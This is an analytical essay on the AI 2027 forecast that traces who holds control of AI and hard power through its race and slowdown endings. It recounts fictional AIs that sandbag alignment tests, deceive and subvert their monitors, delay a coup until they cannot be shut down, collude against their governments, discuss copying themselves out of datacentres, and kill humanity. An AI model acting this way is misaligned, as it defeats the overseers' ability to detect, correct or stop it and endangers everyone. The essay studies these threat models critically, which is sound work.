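# Who ends up in control in AI 2027's race and slowdown endings

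## AI 2027 and how to tell who is in control

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a forecast written as a story about American and Chinese developers building superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI that may be working against the company that made it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and in 2030 an AI kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops to investigate, humanity survives, and a small group of American executives and officials directs the AIs. In both endings, two powers compete and control ends up in very few hands.

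The scenario was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, until 2024. It appeared on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite the prose. The scenario drew about a million visitors in its first few weeks, according to the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read it.

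How Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 affects how much confidence its endings deserve. They started from the present and asked what would happen next, writing first the period up to mid-2025 and then one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, four-hour games in which 8 to 14 people play out the arrival of advanced AI. The games begin in April 2027 of the story because, according to the AI Futures Project, that is the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The committee's vote and everything that follows it come after that period.

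The two endings also have different origins. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, following whatever seemed most plausible to them. They added the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. For that ending, they started from the branching point, with a misaligned AI and a dangerous concentration of power already in place, and asked what would most likely leave humans in control. The race ending is therefore their guess at what happens, while the slowdown ending is their guess at how people would keep control if they did keep it. It is a misreading to treat the two as equally likely.

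Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending. On the scenario's home page they write that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they are aiming for predictive accuracy. They think the vote to slow down is the better vote, but they reject many of the later choices in both branches. They also concede that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its developers meant it to have. They published their recommendation in July 2026 in a separate scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which sums up the earlier forecast as predicting either extinction or irreversible concentration of power.

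The year in the title is softer than it looks, too. In a note of November 2025 the authors explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and that their median estimates fell somewhat later. (On one near-term point the forecast did well: Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), credits it with predicting the quick rise of coding agents in early 2026.)

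### The story up to the vote

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the leading companies to avoid singling out real ones. OpenBrain leads in the United States, with its domestic rivals three to nine months behind, and DeepCent leads in China. OpenBrain's strategy is to build a series of AIs that are good at AI research (Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on) and use each one to speed up work on the next.

In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing, much of it on older chips, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain's best models. The General Secretary responds by starting to nationalise Chinese AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent and pool their data, methods and chips, and the state builds a guarded datacentre zone for them at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027, someone in Washington suggests nationalising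 OpenBrain, but the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it. China therefore enters the decisive year with one AI project under one party, while the United States has several companies and a government that mostly watches them.

Soon after OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to officials, Chinese spies and hackers steal the model's weights, the multi-terabyte file of numbers that makes up a trained AI. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, so DeepCent now has an AI that it had not managed to build. The White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team, the first real tightening of state control over the company. The President also authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage because the Chinese have already cut their main site off from outside networks.

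By August 2027 AIs dominate AI research, and the balance looks like this:

| August 2027 | OpenBrain | Other US companies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing | 20% | about 50% | 10% |
| Distance behind OpenBrain | none | roughly six months | two months |
| Progress multiplier | 25 | no figure | 10 |

The progress multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic research goes with AI help than without it. At 25, OpenBrain makes as much progress on its methods in one week as its people would make in 25 weeks alone. (Better methods account for about half of all AI progress. The rest comes from more chips, and the multiplier leaves that half out.)

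A two-month lag matters at these speeds. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, so DeepCent in August is about where OpenBrain was two months earlier. At its current pace, DeepCent would need five months to do the research that OpenBrain now does in two, so the gap will grow unless something changes. AI 2027 also expects it to grow, and cites tighter American controls on chip exports as a further reason. China's one advantage is that it doesn't have to divide its chips among rivals. According to the main text, DeepCent uses almost all of China's AI computing power, though the figures in a footnote add up to only about three quarters.

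In September OpenBrain has Agent-4. A single copy does AI research better than any human, and the company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Agent-4 is misaligned. OpenBrain trains its models on a Spec, a written set of goals and rules, but most of the training rewards success at difficult tasks. Outside a narrow area that the company can check, the training process cannot distinguish honest answers from answers that only look honest. The goals that score best differ from the goals in the Spec. Agent-4 intends to build its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4.

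OpenBrain's safety team uncovers circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is scheming. Agent-3, which monitors the new model, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as if they had been underperforming on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect concepts of deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The researchers describe the evidence in an internal memo and ask the company to suspend Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues add in a footnote that such behavior could very plausibly go unnoticed. This is a large concession, since the vote takes place only because the researchers noticed the scheming.

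In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause. The White House worries about misalignment, jobs, and OpenBrain becoming too powerful for a private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and government officials that manages the firm. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest, so the government's control over the company is still limited.

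The worried researchers want the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a slowdown would give up the American lead. The chief executive proposes continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and better monitoring. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending.

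If the same ten people vote in both branches, two of them vote differently. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment, but both are also present in the race branch. The chips, the Chinese project and Agent-4 are the same in both branches at the point where they split.

### What counts as one centre of control

Writers on world politics call a world unipolar, bipolar or multipolar depending on whether it has one, two or several independent centres of power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "singleton" for the most extreme unipolar case. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its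 domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

Bostrom deliberately leaves open who or what the agency is. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody else can threaten. It can be good, bad or neutral. Bostrom thinks a good one could end arms races and other problems that independent powers cannot solve among themselves. He also warns that when one state goes bad, others can overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, but under a bad singleton there would be no other states to do so. A singleton could still contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does.

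The term "singleton" is broad enough to help compare the very different endings of *AI 2027*. An AI that exterminates humanity and a committee that hands out a basic income could both be singletons, since the term applies whenever a single decision-making body is in control, whether or not the outcome is moral.

Bostrom's second power is hard to observe in a world that is changing month by month, and it may arrive late. A narrower condition, single control, is easier to date. Single control exists when no rival can block or replace whoever directs the strongest AIs and the forces those AIs run. This comes close to Bostrom's first power alone. A group could have single control for some time before it levied a tax or moved a border, and the public might not know that it did.

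### Four questions to ask at any date

Whether a world has reached single control depends on facts that a timeline of events tends to bury. Four questions bring them out.

1. Who commands the strongest AIs?
2. Who holds hard power?
3. Who could still stop or replace them?
4. Whose interests are served?

Someone commands an AI only if it actually works towards the goals they give it. A company's AI may work towards something else, even though the company owns it and the chief executive gives it orders. Hard power is the ability to coerce, through armies, robots, weapons and the computing that runs them. It is a separate question because in 2027 the people with the best AIs are not the people with the soldiers. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect command of the AIs and hard power to merge later. They argue that once an army of AI-controlled drones and robots is stronger than the human army, whoever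 controls the AIs has hard power, and it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for.

The question about stopping or replacing matters most, because single control by definition means the answer is no. The question about interests identifies the principal, which is the person, government, committee or other AI whose orders or interests an AI actually serves.

In August 2027, OpenBrain's management commands the strongest AI, Agent-3, and runs hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Agent-3 has already drifted from its Spec. It flatters people and tells them what looks good, but it isn't scheming against anyone and mostly does what it's told. DeepCent's management commands the second-strongest AI, an improved version of the stolen Agent-2.

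The two governments hold the hard power. They have the armies and nuclear weapons, and the Americans have not yet connected the newest models to military command and control. The companies have a lot of computing power, but the state can take it. White House officials have drawn up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

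Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the executive branch, led by the President, as basically the only actor in the United States that can stop OpenBrain. They consider Congress and the courts too slow, too divided or deferential, and too poorly informed. In July, the trailing companies lobby for rules that would slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the President supports OpenBrain. Even so, by August the White House is wiretapping the company's employees and ordering it to restrict its internet connections, and the two have agreed on an emergency shutdown system for datacentres.

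Force is the only way either country can be certain of stopping the other. The Pentagon is planning strikes on Chinese datacentres. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. China also wants an arms control treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere.

The AIs serve the two governments' ideas of national security and OpenBrain's commercial ambitions. They don't directly serve the American public's wishes; OpenBrain's net approval is falling towards minus 40%.

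In August 2027 there are therefore two centres of power, Washington with OpenBrain and Beijing with DeepCent. Two is a better count than three because OpenBrain has no force of its own and complies with the orders it gets, although the October retreat over the chief executive gives some support to counting it separately from the White House. The two centres are unequal, and neither side expects the arrangement to last, because officials in both capitals have concluded that a small lead in AI could soon become a decisive military advantage.

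A month later, it is already less clear who is in control on the American side. Agent-4 handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity and has significant control over its daily operations, while management still has formal authority.

### Three ways to miscount

AI 2027 treats Agent-4 as a single actor, even though OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it in September 2027. When people inside the project say that Agent-4 did or thinks something, they mean the whole collective. AI 2027 adopts the same usage and defends it in a footnote, arguing that the collective is much more homogeneous than any human organisation and has nowhere near the same internal factions. Its best evidence is that the collective seeks to preserve itself and expand its influence, much as corporations and bureaucracies do, because survival helps it achieve its other goals. A single copy does not care whether somebody shuts it down,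 because shutdowns are routine in research and resisting them would slow the work.

Kokotajlo applied the same reasoning to the whole world in a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He imagined one to five leading companies, each running a million copies of its one to three top AIs. He reckoned that these millions of running programs would amount to about ten minds that decide almost everything.

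The argument for counting the copies as one actor is good, but it requires that they share goals and can act together on them, and either condition could fail. Copies of one model would naturally start with shared goals. But a year passes inside the collective every week, and AI 2027 mentions that new ideas spread and mutate in it and that medium-sized subdivisions also try to preserve themselves. Factions in human organisations begin the same way. AI 2027 describes the effect as small, but nobody has run such a collective to find out.

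The ability to act together is even more fragile. Copies count as one actor only while they can coordinate. In the slowdown ending, the committee locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, and isolated copies then give investigators contradictory stories. One company can also contain two actors. Agent-3 and Agent-4 both belong to OpenBrain, and Agent-3's tests help expose Agent-4.

Another mistake is to treat a government as in control when it rules in name only. AI 2027 compares the humans at OpenBrain in September 2027 to the company's own board of directors, which is formally in charge but can barely follow what happens below it. Later in the race ending, whole governments are in that position. By mid-2028 Agent-5 still needs permission for high-level decisions, and the authorities almost always grant it. That approval rate proves little, because a government with an excellent adviser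 might also say yes nearly every time. A better test is whether a refusal would stop Agent-5. By then Agent-5 has also completely subverted the system that is supposed to monitor it, so officials have no reliable way to discover that they ought to refuse. A government's official label can be misleading too. The slowdown ending closes with a world government under United Nations branding, but AI 2027 says it is obviously under American control.

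The last mistake is to count each signatory of a treaty as a separate centre of control. In both endings, the United States and China sign a treaty that a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces. Under a traditional arms treaty, each state does keep separate control, because it keeps its own weapons and can withdraw. But if the signatories hand their weapons and computing to an enforcer that neither can override, they can no longer stop each other or the enforcer.

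Bostrom allows for this when he writes that a superintelligent singleton might subtly enforce a few background conditions and go almost unnoticed in daily life. He also counts a self-enforcing moral code as a possible singleton, provided it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across all of world society. That condition matters because an enforcer that only prevented war between two countries might be impossible to remove and still leave most decisions to others. So we can learn very little from the number of signatures on a treaty until we know whether either signatory could still switch the enforcer off, and how much of the world the treaty covers.

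## Tracing control in the race ending

In the race ending, the United States and China sign such a treaty in 2029. By then neither government has been in control for at least a year. Humans lose control around the end of 2027, two AIs then hold the world between them, and in 2029 those two become one. These are the answers to the four questions at each step:

| Date | Who commands the strongest AIs | Who holds hard power | Who could still stop or replace them | Whose interests are served |
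|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027, after the vote | OpenBrain in name, Agent-4 increasingly in fact | The two governments | The Oversight Committee, the President, or China by force | OpenBrain's in daily work, Agent-4's in the design of its successor |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | The two governments | The same people | Agent-4's |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | The two governments | The same people, probably for the last time | Agent-4's |
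| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 in America, DeepCent-2 in China | The governments, but passing to the two AIs | Each AI could block the other | Agent-4's and DeepCent-2's |
| Early 2029 | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | The two AIs | Each AI could block the other | Agent-4's and DeepCent-2's |
| Late 2029 to 2035 | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 | Nobody | Agent-4's and its Chinese counterpart's |

The last row covers six years because the killing of almost everyone in mid-2030 doesn't change any of the four answers.

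### One goal for Agent-5

After the vote, OpenBrain announces new safety measures. In practice it makes quick fixes, such as a change to the Spec and a little retraining. The warning signs disappear, but Agent-4 remains misaligned. The worried researchers have lost the debate and can only hope they were wrong.

Agent-4's main task is now the research needed to build Agent-5. It has to work out how to give a new AI the goals it intends, which its makers failed to do. It has far more labour for this than they did. AI 2027 describes 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at 60 times human speed, while OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers on its secret project. Copies of Agent-3 help those researchers, but the researchers can't trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that only looks good.

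Agent-4 gives Agent-5 a single goal, to "make the world safe for Agent-4". Agent-5 is supposed to accumulate power and remove threats so that the Agent-4 collective can grow and flourish however it wants. Agent-4 doesn't copy its own goals into Agent-5 because it doesn't know exactly what they are. Training has left it with drives to do impressive research, to gain knowledge and resources, and to preserve and strengthen the collective. Some of these conflict, and some may be habits that Agent-4 would drop if it thought about them. Sorting them out is a philosophical problem as well as a technical one, so Agent-4 postpones it.

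From November 2027, Agent-5 is therefore something like a trustee for Agent-4. It runs things for Agent-4's benefit, although Agent-4 hasn't decided what to do with them. Agent-5 is more capable, but Agent-4 is its principal.

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, went through the scenario month by month in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025). He describes Agent-5's goal as a form of corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI helps its makers stay in charge of it and correct it. He wonders why the humans in the story don't emphasize corrigibility more. Agent-5's goal fits the term only loosely, because "make the world safe for Agent-4" doesn't obviously require Agent-5 to accept correction, and Agent-5 could keep Agent-4 safe while ignoring its orders.

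That gap gives some support to an objection in Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response*, which argues that an advanced AI might fear misalignment in its own successor, much as humans do, and might delay work on Agent-5 until it had strong guarantees. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly agree, and list the difficulty of aligning a successor as one reason an AI might try to escape instead of building one. But they think the problem is easier for Agent-4 than for people, partly because Agent-4 can consider designs that contain literal copies of itself. If Gatlen is right, the race ending stalls at its first step, while the Oversight Committee can still shut Agent-4 down.

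### How Agent-5 gains authority

In November Agent-4 comes to understand its own internal workings and rebuilds itself as Agent-5, which is faster and more orderly. OpenBrain debates the risks and then deploys Agent-5 inside the company, where 400,000 copies share one memory. Older models still monitor it, but Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to do this well and Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side. Agent-5 deceives its overseers about its goals, and they see it as safe and extraordinarily useful.

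Agent-5 gains authority by offering people what they already want. It can improve datacentres, invent profitable products, ease OpenBrain's dealings with the bureaucracy and help the military defeat China in the arms race. The Oversight Committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy in all these areas. The committee's members are easy to persuade because they have already decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened since.

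By December, Cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and most do so for hours a day. Those who refuse lose out to rivals who accept its help. Agent-5 starts to subtly slant its advice and to trade favours, for instance by letting one politician know what another would support.

Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid making Agent-5 irresistibly persuasive. They write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is believable, but only because Agent-5, unlike an ordinary lobbyist, advises the company, the Cabinet and the generals all at once, and in December 2027 no official has an equally good adviser who could check what it says. If officials had a second AI that they trusted and that didn't share Agent-5's goals, lobbyist-level skill would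 seem much less likely to be enough.

Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December, but it doesn't, because humans could probably still shut it down. They also have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical capabilities. If Agent-5 delays colonising space by a few years, it loses only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually reach, whereas it could lose everything in a failed coup. So it mostly follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out.

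Harms thinks an AI at Agent-4's level would act sooner, copying itself out of its datacentres and preparing for a shutdown, because leaving the American government with an off switch is also risky. If a scandal did lead to a shutdown, he expects that countries such as India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host the AI in return for its help. More governments in the race ending would then have a powerful AI on their territory, and much earlier.

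### The refused pause and the last month

By November DeepCent has fallen three months behind. The General Secretary is frightened because he understands that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States bring about regime change in China, and because Chinese safety researchers have persuaded him that misalignment is a serious danger. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. Most of the American public wants to negotiate.

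OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees. But by then Agent-5 holds the lead, and it doesn't serve him. The President is wrong about who commands the strongest AI, so he turns down a rival who wants to stop.

AI 2027 names December 2027 as probably the last month when people could realistically have kept control. It doesn't explain the choice of month in one place, but the surrounding events suggest the reasoning. In December, humans can probably still switch Agent-5 off, and Agent-5 plans accordingly. Within a few months, it will know everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the US government, and most senior officials will trust its advice and feel that losing it would be disabling. By mid-2028, it completely controls OpenBrain's computing.

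Humans may well still be able to shut the AI down after December. In AI 2027, the military doesn't hand over its decisions until 2028, so American forces could presumably still destroy a datacentre in January. People first lose the ability to find out that they should do this, and to agree on doing it while the AI they would be destroying advises nearly everyone involved.

This fits an older argument by the scenario's lead author. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, when people who want to reduce the risk lose the ability to do much about it. This could happen years before AIs visibly rule anything. In one example, AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that nobody can get governments to take AI risk seriously. Kokotajlo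 also allowed that people might lose their influence gradually over several years. December 2027 is probably best read as the steepest part of such a decline, since no single event at the end of that month makes control impossible.

Harms puts the turning point slightly earlier. He agrees that humans have basically lost once Agent-5 can influence the people who are supposed to control it, which would happen in November. In his own most likely timeline, humans mostly lose control during 2028, though he thinks that difference hardly matters.

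A larger problem with the December 2027 date is that almost all the evidence for it concerns the US government, for which it is well supported. Applying the same date to China is closer to an assumption. The General Secretary has shown more fear of misalignment than the President has, and he commands a nuclear-armed state. Humans as a whole have lost control by then only if the Chinese leadership either cannot stop Agent-5 or is about to fall under the influence of its own AI. By 2028 the Chinese AIs advise Beijing on its military build-up, but the race ending barely describes how they won the trust of leaders who had just asked for a pause.

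### Two AI powers behind two states

In the first half of 2028, copies of Agent-5 think at about 200 times human speed, so the collective gains roughly a century of experience in six months. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The economy booms, and copies of Agent-5 in government manage the job losses so well that people are happy to be replaced by AI. Researchers who had predicted disaster are mocked.

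DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, but it understands the situation better than any human does. It recognises that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it had the chance. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Gatlen finds this cooperation implausible because the two are so unequal in power.

Each AI then urges its own side to arm. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons and prepare a nuclear first strike, and it promises weapons that can resist China's. American commanders reluctantly take humans out of military decisions. The Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing, and each country's build-up gives the other a good reason to continue. Both governments are handing their military power to two AIs that have already agreed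 to work against them, while believing that they are protecting themselves from each other.

In the *New York Times* interview *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) asked Kokotajlo why governments would keep saying yes to the AI. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine that one country keeps its superintelligence locked up while another lets its own redesign the economy and the armed forces. After a year or so, he said, the second country would have complete technological dominance and might be able to shoot down the first country's nuclear missiles. A president who believes this will be very sympathetic to an AI that promises to transform the economy in one year if he cuts regulations, and in ten years if he doesn't.

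In the special economic zones that result, both governments waive the usual rules and let AI act as central planner. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for very high pay, and Agent-5 instructs them in every detail of factory construction through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Some of the new factories make weapons or consumer goods, but most of the capacity goes toward expanding production. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

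Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that the zones' economy would double in about a year on its own, and faster while it trades with the human economy. The ordinary world economy takes about twenty years to double. They note that a modern car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. They also assume that superintelligent managers could convert factories about five times faster than countries did during the Second World War.

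Douthat was most sceptical of this step. He argued that someone still has to provide land and supply chains, and he would bet on five to ten years passing between the AI designing its best robot and large numbers of factories making it. Kokotajlo called that reasonable but expected it to go substantially faster. If Douthat is right, human armies could remain the stronger force well into the 2030s, and people would have much longer to notice what was wrong. But the extra time alone wouldn't restore their control, because they lost it before the robots arrived.

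Throughout this period the world is bipolar, and the two independent centres of power are Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. Each can block the other because it increasingly runs a great power's weapons and factories. People see Washington and Beijing arming against each other and mistake them for the two centres.

### From two AIs to one

In 2029, after much AI-assisted debate, the two governments agree to stop the build-up and replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1. Its purpose is to carry out a bargain between the two AIs, which are misaligned and would rather not fight each other, but the governments believe it will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. Each country replaces its old chips under international monitoring, and once Consensus-1 has replaced both AIs, it has no rival.

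The race ending reaches single control with this merger. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't name a month for it, but it comes between one and two years after the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control. Until then, two is the better count, because the AIs have separate forces and could still go to war with each other. One could argue for an earlier date, since two AIs that cooperate against humanity already act as one power towards humans.

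Politicians and managers keep their jobs in late 2029, but only as a charade, and most other people live on a luxurious basic income. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower them, but each week without treachery makes people trust the AIs more. People have no bargaining power either because, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans." A government that depends on its people for taxes and soldiers has to worry about strikes and mutinies, but Consensus-1 gets both its labour and its army from robots. It still waits because more power makes success more certain, which is also why Agent-5 didn't attempt a coup.

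By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live, and for about three months it builds around them. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an impediment and kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

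This is one of the most disputed steps in the story. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though in the same scenario cancer and ageing are curable by 2029. He estimates that cleaner air, immediate detection of infections and a modest boost to immunity together could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

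Buterin says this defence works only if Consensus-1 does not control all local security forces, cannot disable their defences by hacking, and does not dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. By 2030 in the race ending, it has captured governments and the media, so at least the last condition fails and probably the first does too. His objection is therefore weaker against the final attack than against the events of 2028 and 2029, when he would expect other countries and their AIs to be building their own defences.

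Harms doubts the attack for a different reason. He thinks a superintelligent singleton wouldn't need a special weapon to get humans out of the way, and might domesticate them instead. Whether it would remove them at all depends on the goals of Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart. Kokotajlo and colleagues give Agent-4 no concern for human preferences, but they say it is quite plausible that a real AI in its position would have some. Even a little concern might leave people alive in 2035, though still without control.

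By then in the story, Consensus-1's machines have put rings of satellites around the sun, and datacentres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures, about as close to humans as corgis are to wolves, sit in office-like rooms and excitedly approve of the results. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this Agent-4's version of utopia, and it follows from the goal that Agent-4 gave Agent-5 in 2027.

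AI 2027 adds in a footnote that the Chinese counterpart of Agent-4 is also represented in this utopia. Its goals may be somewhat different, but the details were left out because they "didn't seem important". The final order thus has one centre of control and two sets of goals to satisfy, neither of which comes from a government. China's leaders, whose AI betrayed them, lose everything in the race ending.

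## Tracing control in the slowdown ending

The slowdown ending leaves humans in command of the strongest AIs, but only ten to twenty of them. A committee of American executives and officials takes charge of the country's leading AIs in November 2027. By 2030 the AIs it commands can help to overthrow the Chinese government without bloodshed. These are the answers to the four questions along the way:

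| Date | Who commands the strongest AIs | Who holds hard power | Who could still stop or replace them | Whose interests are served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027, after the vote | The Oversight Committee, against Agent-4's resistance | The two governments | The President, or China by force | The committee's, and less and less Agent-4's |
| November 2027 | The enlarged Oversight Committee | The two governments | The President, or China by force | The committee's |
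| May 2028 | The committee in America, DeepCent-2 increasingly in China | The two governments, with small robot armies that the AIs run | Each side could block the other | The committee's and DeepCent-2's |
| Early 2029 | The committee | The committee | The committee's own members, or Congress if they split | The committee's, and DeepCent-2's in space |
| 2030 | The committee, or whoever has won control of it | The same people | Possibly nobody | The same people's, and DeepCent-2's in space |

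AI 2027 gives no date for the start of single control, so early 2029 is an estimate. In August 2028 the United States and China start replacing their AI chips under a treaty. The work takes several months, and in October the new chips are still a minority. By then China's AI has secretly agreed to let the Americans do more or less what they like on Earth. Once most of the new chips are running, the Chinese leadership has no AI on its side, and no other country has an AI nearly as capable as the American one.

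### Shutting down Agent-4

OpenBrain doesn't switch Agent-4 off after the vote to slow down, because the committee members who want to go faster are still powerful. Instead, it locks the memory shared by Agent-4's half a million copies, so they have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models read everything. The company also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise.

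The researchers take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies all claim that the work is too complicated for humans, but their stories diverge under detailed follow-up questions. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly learned how to read an AI's internal workings, and has hidden this so that it could give its successor the goals it wanted. Management shuts Agent-4 down based on this evidence.

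Humans therefore regain control because Agent-4 never prepared a detailed cover story. This is a little surprising, since Agent-4 does research better than any human and already knows that people suspect it. If its copies had agreed on their answers in advance, the interrogation might have produced nothing. The committee's majority for investigating was also only 6–4.

### What each Safer model gains and gives up

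OpenBrain then builds a new line of models. It first has them "think in English", writing out their reasoning in words people can read. Agent-4 had reasoned in long strings of numbers that even Agent-3 could not follow. Researchers also avoid training the written reasoning to look nice, because that would teach the model to hide things.

| Model | Ready by | Capability | Can humans follow its reasoning? | Aligned? |
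|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | November 2027 | Speeds up AI research 20 times, against 70 for Agent-4 | Yes | No |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About the level of Agent-4 in October | Yes | Yes |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Speeds up AI research 200 times and beats top experts at nearly everything | No, but Safer-2 can | Yes, according to the safety case |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Vastly smarter than the best humans in every field | No | Yes, according to the safety case |

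Safer-1 is much slower than Agent-4, but people can read its thoughts. It is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same things as before, but anyone reading its thoughts would soon notice a plot. Researchers use it as a testbed, training many misaligned models, reading their thoughts to see how each one departs from the Spec, and adjusting the training until the resulting model follows it. The method that works produces Safer-2 and uses far more of the computing budget for alignment, perhaps 40% instead of 1%.

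Safer-3 loses this readability. It uses a more advanced design that resembles Agent-4's, and humans rely on Safer-2 to check it. From then on, each model checks the next in the same way.

AI 2027 acknowledges that its alignment assumptions are optimistic but doesn't list them. Several are easy to find. The model's written thoughts have to reflect what it is really doing. Hundreds of researchers have to find a training method that instils the right goals within about two months. Alignment then has to survive the step from Safer-2 to Safer-3, when a weaker AI judges a much stronger one. According to a footnote, OpenBrain even enlists the misaligned Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, the first model in the chain, because research has become too fast for people to keep up alone.

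By April no one can check the assumptions any longer. The AIs have written most of Safer-4's safety case (the structured argument that it is safe to use) and most of the tests. The alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they won't find out until it's too late. Some of them beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind. Nearly the same argument wins the vote in the race ending. If the team has made a mistake, the committee commands Safer-4 in name only, and every later row of the table is wrong.

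### Six companies become one

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain spends October training a weaker model than it had in September, while DeepCent keeps going. As a result, the two companies have AIs of similar ability by December. OpenBrain can protect itself only by getting more computing power, and most of the computing power it could get belongs to its American rivals.

The White House has had a plan for this since August. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn in a footnote that carrying it out would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the rival chief executives resisted, and suggest that the government might win them over by including them. The President does this in November. The leaders of the top five trailing companies want to keep their power, and they trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree not to sue and to accept token payments for their chips in return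 for joining OpenBrain, along with much of their staff, under a new governance structure.

The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to shut down the five companies' most advanced AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The United States has about 70% in all, but the remaining 20% is scattered among small clusters, needed for critical work, or too hard to secure. DeepCent has 10%, so OpenBrain has a five-to-one advantage. The advantage matters more than it would have a year earlier, because AIs do all the AI research in both countries and clever human researchers can no longer make up for a shortage of chips.

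Almost no independent check on OpenBrain remains inside the United States. An opposition party, a court or a newspaper that wanted a second AI to assess Safer-3 could not find one of similar quality elsewhere. The five rivals, which were lobbying for rules to slow OpenBrain down as recently as July, are now its partners. They can see much more of OpenBrain from the inside, but their leaders now have a stake in its success.

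AI 2027 calls this soft nationalisation. The term accurately describes what happens to the chips, but not how much the executives gain. Before November they ran companies that were losing the AI race, and now they help direct a project on which the state's security depends.

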